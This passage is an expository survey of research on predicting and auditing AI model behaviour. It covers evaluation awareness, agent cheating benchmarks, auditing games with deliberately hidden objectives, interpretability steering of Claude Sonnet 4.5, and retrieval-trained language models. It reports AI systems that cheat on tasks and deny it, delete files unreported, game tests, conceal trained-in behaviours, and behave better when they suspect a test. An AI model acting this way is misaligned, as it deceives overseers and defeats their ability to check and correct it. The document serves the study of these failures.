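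Replayed conversations also look much less like tests. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify records as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each ordinary test as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. By Santos-Grueiro's limit, a model can change its behaviour less in tests that are harder to tell from real use, though a better detector might find a difference that GPT-5.2 missed.

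The method tests a change of model version directly while holding the users' earlier messages fixed. It doesn't cover requests that nobody has made yet, or anything beyond the next reply. An agent working on a codebase, by contrast, may take hundreds of actions that each depend on files and services outside the conversation. To replay such work safely, the team had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real record 11.6 per cent of the time. After the team gave the imitating model the original record, the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

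Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OpenAI had little reason to expect these forecasts to work, because people may not volunteer their more sensitive chats and the uses of AI have changed since the chats were collected.

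### Using a model's account of itself

Altman pointed out that people can ask Thompson for the reasons behind an opinion. Researchers have begun to measure whether a language model's reasons help anyone predict what it will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It then has to predict how the first model will answer the new question, with or without reading the first model's explanation. The measure is

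simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. If that is the real reason, the model should change its decision when the applicant's income rises but not when their address changes. If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 10 percentage points.

The comparison is necessary because a predictor can often guess the second answer from the first without any explanation. The study concludes that models' explanations help. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same kind of test to compare models' own explanations with written summaries of which parts of the input influenced the answer. Explanations that help a machine may not help a person, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests human users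 as well as language models.

If an explanation improves predictions of a model's later answers, it contains information about those answers. It may not describe the computation behind the first answer, since a reason made up afterwards can still match how the model usually answers. This may not matter for prediction. These experiments also keep the model and most of the input the same, and normally give the model nothing to hide.

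Models report their own behaviour less reliably when they have broken a rule. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with set limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The models tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not part of the task. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either. Someone who relied on the models' own accounts would have predicted too little cheating. The institute cautioned that cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive.

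### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

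Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
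| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but with only 25 scenarios, the difference between the first two models means very little.

Each rate describes one model version in a fixed set of scenarios. It is a poor guide to other versions, even from the same company, since the rates for Google's three models in the table differ by a factor of almost eight. It is less clear how well a rate carries over to new tasks. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. InternetUA describes Anthropic research that gives this view some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This is evidence of a connection,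 but it does not allow anyone to calculate the rate on a new task from the rate in Gray Swan's scenarios.

Even on a single kind of task, the measured rate of cheating depends on how researchers measure it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of one cybersecurity benchmark that put the rate anywhere from 0.3 to 37.1 per cent, partly because they counted different things. It also finds that the wording of the instructions changes the rate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants opportunities to cheat so that a program can detect automatically when a model takes them.

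Agents may also behave differently when they work with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time once they had seen a teammate cheat. If the cheat was labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When agents moved to a new problem with no record of anyone else's attempts, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate among agents working alone is therefore weak evidence of how agents will behave in a long project where many of them read one another's work.

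### Questions that behaviour answers well

Predictions of a model's behaviour are most accurate when the model is known and the kind of work is familiar. Developers can then estimate how often the model will show a common fault, usually to within a factor of a few, and whether a large change from the previous version will be for better or worse. Customers can find out which of two models cheats much more on tasks like their own, and which kinds of easy question a model is likely to get wrong. If future prompts resemble past ones, developers can also get rough warnings of failures up to a thousand times rarer than those their tests would reveal directly.

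Predictions are much weaker for very rare failures and for abilities that no earlier model had. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. They suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. Even that would fail if the danger came from something the new model can do that no earlier user had asked for.

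## Experiments that compare testing from outside with looking inside

Looking inside a model might reveal a fault that no prompt has triggered yet. To measure how much this helps, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask investigators who don't know what is wrong to find it. The researchers vary what the investigators can use.

### A model that flatters its grader

Companies train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a second network trained to score their answers as human raters would. A chatbot could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how one group of researchers deliberately trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this.

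1. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and taught the model that reward models really make them.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It then exploited errors outside this set too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores and not just 47 separate habits.
3. The model readily admitted this aim, so they trained it never to do so.

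Four other teams then investigated the model. Only three could read a sample of its training data, and the teams' access to the model itself also varied. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour. They had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

Of the four teams, only the three with the training data succeeded. Their breakthrough came when they found the small set of training documents about reward models' errors. They could then read the full list of errors in those documents or ask the model for it.

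Several methods gave clues. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When investigators gave it the beginning of a private note about what it should remember not to mention, its continuation sometimes mentioned reward models. The best team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active. One of these features responded most strongly to the documents about reward models.

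Anthropic later found the documents equally well by searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence. This suggests that the data mattered most in this game. The internals were one of several ways to find the right part of it, though using them had at first looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

Looking inside the model was more useful for explaining a particular answer. For example, when the model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching for similar texts finds only other recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward models' errors, and the researchers turned these features on and off to show that they cause the model to add chocolate.

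This exercise is only weak support for an "MRI for AI", though Amodei cited it as early support. Only one team worked without the data, and its one failure doesn't show how far a team with the internals alone would have got. Anthropic also warns that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real fault.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human investigators can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They used Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, to make 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, but others are rare. For example, one kind of model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally,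 and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. To hide it, they either trained the model to imitate evasive answers or used a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Before the training to hide the behaviour, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

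The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. At the end of each investigation, it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
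| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No additional tool | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Strengthening an "honesty" pattern in the activations | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside any conversation. The second tool makes it write what the user would say next. Neither tool requires access to weights or activations, and neither does starting the model's answers for it. But all three go well beyond observing how a model behaves. An interviewer, for example, can't make a job applicant begin an answer with particular words or speak the interviewer's part.

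The helper made a large difference because it wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results. With one of these tools, the agent exposed the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped expose this behaviour.

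Text completion succeeded partly because of how the team made the models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to write similar documents when it continues plain text. The tool succeeded on such models 87 per cent of the time after the weaker hiding method and 83 per cent after the stronger one. The overall rate was 58 per cent, which implies a rate of about 31 per cent for models trained on conversations. A company's real model may not have been trained on thousands of descriptions of its own fault, so text completion may work less well on it.

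### What the tools that look inside added

Five of the tools used the models' internals. One was a sparse autoencoder. The *logit lens* shows which words a model would predict if its computation stopped partway. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The last two tools strengthened a pattern in the activations while the model answered, one associated with honesty and the other with confessing. On average, the five tools changed the success rate as follows:

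| How the team planted the behaviour | How they hid it | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker method | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker method | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger method | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger method | 3.8 points lower |

The honesty tool did badly on every type of model, which lowers these averages. The other four tools average about 51 per cent in the first row, clearly better than ordinary chat but still far below text completion.

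The comparison may understate what internal access can do. Three of the white-box tools examined the model's activations on 50 general prompts, whereas the helper wrote prompts based on what the agent suspected at the time. A behaviour that appears only with certain users might leave little trace in the activations on general prompts.

Both approaches did poorly on the best-hidden models, which had learned from conversations and then gone through the stronger hiding method. The average success rate across all the tools on these models was 22 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

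### Evidence that did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Often it did, but the agent still failed. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give several reasons for it.

Plain text completion was a useful tool, but the agent never used it in two thirds of the investigations that offered it. When agents could choose the first words of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

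Tools also misled agents. Petri mostly stages opportunities for sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviours involve. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without it, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri did help agents find models that give in to mistaken users, raising successes from 17 of 64 attempts to 41. But it reduced successes on a behaviour about animal welfare from 60 of 64 attempts to 37. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time on these false confessions.

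Good evidence did not always lead the agents to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Agents also misread evidence from testing behaviour. Petri's summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

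Evidence from inside a model can help an investigator decide how to test its behaviour. On one version of a model that opposes the regulation of AI, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. The agent used features about regulation and criticism of governments to choose its questions, and the model's answers confirmed its suspicion. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

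Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help. The score also ignores false alarms, a limitation that a better agent would not remove. An agent that succeeds with ten different guesses has usually made about nine wrong ones. In a real investigation, someone would have to check all ten without knowing whether any was right.

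### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its tests

Before releasing a model, a company has to judge it without knowing its faults. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes a white-box audit done before release, which the company believed was the first for a leading model.

One test put Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent, in 100 staged situations that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80 per cent of them it said that the situation looked like a test.

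Outside testers also saw Sonnet 4.5 mention being tested. It did so 16.6 per cent of the time in scenarios from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 answered no more accurately than its predecessors. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 was more honest in Apollo's tests partly because it recognised them.

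Black-box evidence was therefore enough to raise concern, but it could not show whether the model also recognised tests without mentioning them, or how it would have behaved if it had not recognised the tests. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that repeating the same tests would not have helped answer either question.

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model with an earlier stage of its training. In the staged situations, a feature for fake or suspicious content had strengthened more than any other. The researchers then tried to suppress the model's recognition of tests. They used ten features and four directions that came from pairs of sentences. One pair described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and an AI simply having a conversation. The calculation is

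v = (activations after the first sentence) − (activations after the second)

new activations = activations − c · v

where c sets the strength. The researchers chose the strength by trial and error, so that it had a visible effect without making the model incoherent. They applied the change at every token.

| Test | Unaltered model mentions testing | Unaltered model misbehaves | Altered model misbehaves | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
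|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In the first test, all 14 directions made the model mention testing less. Most left misbehaviour at zero or raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. When the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features equally strongly, the model never misbehaved.

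In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had improperly shared a company's techniques with students. During a maintenance period, it could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. After the researchers suppressed the direction associated with testing, the model carried out its routine work and then deleted the files. This is some evidence that the unaltered model had recognised the test without saying so.

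### What else the alteration may have changed

Altering the model may have damaged its reasoning, so it may not behave as the unaltered model would in real use. In the file-deletion example, it did not reason about the deletion, which is unusual when an unaltered model misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that it may have taken whatever actions were available without considering whether they were right. The results with random features make a general disturbance a less likely explanation, but changing one particular direction could still damage the model in a specific way.

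A direction may also represent more than one thing. If it combined recognising tests with thinking about ethics, suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the pairs of sentences do not mention good or bad behaviour. Similarly, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content may make a model notice fewer tests but also make it easier to deceive. That would fit the longer automated conversations, in which altered models mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of their own.

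The 8 to 9 per cent figure is also the highest of 14 results. With only 100 situations, 8 or 9 failures are hard to distinguish statistically from Sonnet 4's 11, so these results are not proof that even the altered model was safer than its predecessor.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement was partly real. Misbehaviour stayed at zero in the test about financial crimes, where the model rarely mentioned testing. The same alterations caused more misbehaviour at an earlier stage of training than in the final model. Trial use before release revealed no surprising difference from the tests. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some but not all of the improvement. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, though it considered the evidence on that point far from conclusive. Recognising a test may have reminded the model of its ethical principles.

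Even this harmless explanation would be a problem for testers, because the same reminder would be absent in real situations. Anthropic responded by calling for more realistic tests. So the white-box audit was mainly useful as a check on the behavioural tests.

### The same problem in newer models

Anthropic's models have continued to recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that this may be more common than the company believes.

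For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each transcript from its automated tests. A judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card's figures: 43 per cent of transcripts reached the threshold, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, so readers cannot tell whether the model behaves better in tests than in real use, or by how much.

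*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that put models in a situation that tempts them to cheat, with or without a line announcing a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but by Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent. This is relevant to the 43 per cent because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But the result comes from a single situation and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

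OpenAI's researchers found the opposite effect in six models. All six did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them its true purpose or a false one changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

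The two results may be compatible, since peralice's added line revealed some of the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence. If so, testers cannot correct a score using only the rate at which a model recognises tests. They would also need to know what the model thinks the test measures, which they may be able to learn from its written reasoning or its activations.

Behavioural evidence also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cited uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

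### Planted faults and natural ones

None of these experiments shows how often either approach would find a fault that developed naturally. A planted fault may be easier to find because short, narrow training tends to change a small part of the model in a way researchers can read. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier research in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after such training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions.

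On the other hand, the models in AuditBench were trained not to confess their planted faults. Many natural faults are not hidden in this way. For instance, the calculator hacking that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 was visible to anyone who checked what the model had done with its browser. Investigators of planted faults also know there is something to find.

Some evidence supports relying on behaviour. Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, and Sonnet 4.5's own remarks showed that it recognised tests. But the best black-box tools lost most of their advantage on the models that were hardest to audit, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite a different auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

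Sonnet 4.5 is a good example for defenders of interpretability. The researchers altered the model's recognition of tests without knowing how it computed its answers, and learned something they could not have learned from its test scores. This fits the Google DeepMind team's argument that interpretability should be judged by its results on concrete tasks. It is much weaker support for an "MRI" that catches most problems, since the tools gave little or no help in finding the best-hidden behaviours in AuditBench.

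Hendrycks and Hiscott deserve part of the credit too, because altering Sonnet 4.5 was a form of the representation engineering they favour. But strengthening a pattern for honesty was the least successful tool in AuditBench, because models confessed to things they had not done. To find out when such alterations can be trusted, researchers need to try them on models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training such models, which act differently when they are being evaluated.

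## Training experiments with models that read retrieved text

The argument for doing without a full explanation includes a recommendation to build models differently where behaviour is not enough to judge them. One proposal is to give a model a *datastore*, a searchable collection of text or facts that it consults while it runs. People can read facts in a datastore, which they can't do with a list of weights. If a model took its answers from a datastore, the passages it fetched might show where each answer came from.

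The easiest way to have a model read retrieved text is to add search to a model that is already trained. A program finds passages related to the user's question and puts them in the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It doesn't change the weights, so the model still has all the facts it learned in training.

A *retrieval-trained model* also uses the datastore during training, which affects what it learns. Each training step nudges up the score of the correct next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose a model would give a rare surname a probability of 0.1 by itself, but 0.9 with a passage that mentions the name. With the passage, the nudge is only a ninth as large, so training does less to store the name in the weights and instead rewards finding names in passages.

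### Borrowing the next word from similar texts

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) found a simple way for stored text to change a model's predictions, which they called kNN-LM, short for "k-nearest-neighbour language model". They added it to models that had already been trained without retrieval, but it shows unusually clearly what a datastore can contribute.

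1. Run the model over a large collection of text. At every position, store some of the model's activations, a list of 1,024 numbers, together with the word that came next.
2. To predict a word in a new text, run the model as usual and find the k stored lists that are closest to its current activations. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024.
3. Let each of these entries vote for its stored next word. An entry at distance d has a vote of size e^(−d), so close matches count most.
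4. Mix the result with the model's own prediction:

p(word) = λ · p_kNN(word) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(word)

Here p_kNN is the word's share of the votes, p_LM is the probability the model assigns to the word without the datastore, and λ is the weight given to the datastore. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the best value of λ was 0.25.

For example, suppose the text so far is "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and the model gives "Ouagadougou" a probability of only 0.10. With k = 3, the search might find these entries:

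| Distance | Stored next word | Size of vote | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ouagadougou | 0.368 | 67% |
| 2 | Ouagadougou | 0.135 | 24% |
| 3 | a | 0.050 | 9% |

The datastore gives "Ouagadougou" a probability of 0.91, and the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30. Because the last step is an addition, we can tell that about three quarters of this probability came from two stored sentences, which anyone can look up, and the other quarter came from the weights in the ordinary way. But the search found those sentences by comparing activations, and nobody has explained why the model's activations put them close together.

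Khandelwal and colleagues first built a datastore from the same articles that the model had trained on. This alone reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. It helped most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and sentences that nearly repeat a stored one. They then gave a model trained on 100 million tokens a datastore of about 3 billion. Its perplexity fell from 19.59 to 13.73, which was better than the 15.17 that the same kind of model reached by training on all 3 billion tokens.

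*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55 per cent of the improvement seen with retrieval without using any datastore, by combining predictions from two different places inside the model. A better score after adding a datastore is therefore weak evidence that the stored text was responsible.

The design also needs a lot of storage, because it keeps a long list of numbers for every token. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) estimate that it takes 40 terabytes for 5 billion tokens. They trained a network with a billion weights to imitate the search results. This network took up 4 gigabytes and made the first word of an answer appear 5.6 times sooner. However, it does not retrieve any documents, so information that had been readable as text is again hidden in weights.

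### Attending to similar passages

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) made retrieval part of training in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. Their model, RETRO, processes text in chunks.

1. It cuts the text into chunks of 64 tokens.
2. A separate network, which stays fixed during training, turns each chunk into a list of numbers. A search finds the chunks in the datastore with the most similar lists.
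3. The search returns each of these chunks along with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document. What followed a similar passage may resemble what comes next here.
4. While RETRO predicts the next chunk, some of its layers attend to the returned text.

In the fourth step, the model computes a score s_j for every position j in the returned text and adds the following to its own activations:

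Σ a_j · V y_j, with a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_i)

Here y_j is the list of activations for position j, and V is a matrix of weights. Positions with high scores contribute most. Later layers then process the result, so we cannot divide a final probability between the datastore and the weights the way we can with kNN-LM.

During training, Borgeaud and colleagues kept the model from retrieving passages from the document it was reading, since those could have contained the words it had to predict. Their largest model had 7.5 billion weights and a datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens. On the Pile, a standard collection of books, code, web pages and other text, it performed about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, which were roughly 25 times larger. Retrieval did not help with mathematics problems or with chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, probably because the datastore contained little that was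 relevant. RETRO and kNN-LM are older than ChatGPT, so the comparisons are weak evidence of how such designs would do against the models of 2026.

Two RETRO results are more relevant to whether retrieval can make a model easier to explain. Borgeaud and colleagues froze the weights of trained models and trained only new parts that read the retrieved passages. This needed 3 per cent as many training sequences as the original training and worked almost as well as training with retrieval from the start. They also switched off retrieval in models that had been trained with it from the start, and these models predicted text only slightly worse than ordinary models of about the same size. So RETRO's weights still seem to have stored most of what an ordinary model's weights do.

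Other designs may move more information out of the weights. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann, 2025) cites research in which models trained with retrieval learned fewer facts about the world but became better at grammar. Developers of limited-memory models go further and deliberately keep facts out of the weights.

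### How much to train on and how much to look up

A developer with a fixed collection of text has to decide how much of it to use for training and how much to put in the datastore. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection and tested the models on nine sets of questions. For each question, a search put the five most relevant passages in the prompt. They trained the models in the ordinary way and added retrieved passages only during the tests.

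Singh and colleagues summarised the results in a formula for the error on the correct answer:

error = P(N, D) − C · N^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore, all in billions. P is the error without retrieval, and everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval. The researchers fitted C, δ, ζ and η separately to each set of questions. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, δ was about 0.6. With the same number of training tokens per weight, a model a tenth of the size would therefore gain about four times as much from the same datastore (10^0.6 ≈ 4). The formula's predictions for models left out of the fitting were typically wrong by about 6 per cent.

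Most of the benefit came from a small datastore. In the median case, a datastore with one token per model weight gave 91 per cent of the largest gain, and making it up to 20 times bigger added the other 9 per cent. The experiments do not show how small the datastore could be before the gain disappeared.

Retrieval also helped when the datastore held only text the models had already trained on. For models with at least 728 million weights, this gave 72 to 92 per cent of the gain from unfamiliar text. Evidently a model can train on a fact without being able to recall it reliably, and a retrieved passage containing the fact makes it available again.

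To compare training on text with retrieving it, the team calculated how much additional training would have produced the same improvement as the datastore. A token of text helped more in training until the model had trained on about five tokens per weight. After that, it helped more in the datastore, and the advantage grew with further training, although the total gain could still be small.

Whether large models benefit less depends on what researchers measure. Small, lightly trained models had the biggest improvements in the probability of the correct answer. But on all six sets of multiple-choice questions with usable results, larger and more thoroughly trained models gained more in accuracy. An invented example shows how both can be true:

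| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the best wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Rises from 1% to 3% | Rises from 2% to 5% | Still wrong |
| Large | Rises from 30% to 36% | Falls from 33% to 30% | Now right |

The passage triples the probability that the small model gives to the right answer, but it also makes the wrong answer more likely. A customer would care more about the large model's improvement.

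Retrieval hardly helped with school mathematics problems. These usually contain all the facts needed, and the search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Retrieval also requires computation that the comparison of tokens leaves out. Preparing the largest datastore used with the smallest model took about 12 times as much computation as training that model. For the largest model, which had a much bigger datastore, preparation took only about a quarter as much computation as training. Each question then takes more computation, because the model has to process the retrieved passages.

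The largest model in the study is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3, and Singh and colleagues used only one, fairly simple search method. Their figure of one token per weight is therefore a poor guide to what the largest models need.

There seems to be no public evidence that the leading developers of 2026 train their models with a datastore from the start, though they do not publish full accounts of their training. Singh and colleagues describe the standard approach as putting all the available data into the weights. Search can be added later in training. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes search agents trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Such a model learns to use search results after its weights already hold a great many facts.

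### Shared wording

Borgeaud and colleagues argued that retrieval makes a model's output more interpretable because people can inspect and change the retrieved passages. The passages are informative only if the model uses them, and researchers disagreed about how the group's model, RETRO, used them.

Web pages repeat one another, so a datastore of trillions of tokens is likely to contain near-copies of some test documents, which RETRO could copy. On WikiText-103, RETRO's perplexity was 3.92 with the full datastore, compared with 22.96 for an ordinary model, and Borgeaud and colleagues attributed part of this gap to such copies. RETRO still did better than an ordinary model on chunks that shared no run of eight or more tokens with any retrieved passage, so they concluded that it could also generalise from what it read.

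Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, looked at single tokens instead. They rebuilt RETRO with 425 million weights and compared its predictions with and without access to the datastore. Retrieval reduced the average error by 11 per cent, most for computer code (42 per cent) and least for Wikipedia (3 per cent). For each token, they then counted the longest run of tokens ending there that also appeared in a retrieved passage. If the passage contains "the old stone bridge" and the text reads "an old stone bridge", the count for "bridge" is 3.

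Nearly all of the improvement came from tokens with a count of at least 1. At a count of 5, the average error was 6 per cent of the error on tokens that appeared in no passage, where retrieval made predictions slightly worse overall. The earlier check had missed most of the effect because a chunk can contain many short matches without sharing eight tokens in a row. Norlund and colleagues concluded that RETRO gained almost exclusively by copying. Their datastore was about 2.5 per cent the size of the original, and they speculate that larger models would do better on tokens that do not overlap.

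"Copying" may be too strong a word for the shortest matches. If a passage says that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, and the model uses the city's name in a sentence of its own, the name has a count of 1. A model that looks facts up should do this. The measure cannot distinguish it from a chance match on a common word or from mindless repetition of a phrase.

Shared wording also affects whether a model learns to use its datastore. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann added retrieval to a model with 345 million weights and limited how many tokens a retrieved passage could share with the 64-token chunk used to find it. When they allowed fewer than 32 shared tokens, the model benefited little from retrieval, even when they later tested it with unrestricted passages. Above that limit, performance improved sharply. When they replaced some of the retrieved text with paraphrases of the chunk,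 the model needed about 40 per cent less training. A model that rarely sees a close match in training may therefore learn to ignore its datastore, in which case a list of retrieved passages would not help explain its answers.

### Did the passage cause the answer?

A model may already know the answer that a retrieved passage contains. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers "Paris" both with and without a passage naming Paris. The answer agrees with the passage, but the passage may not have affected it.

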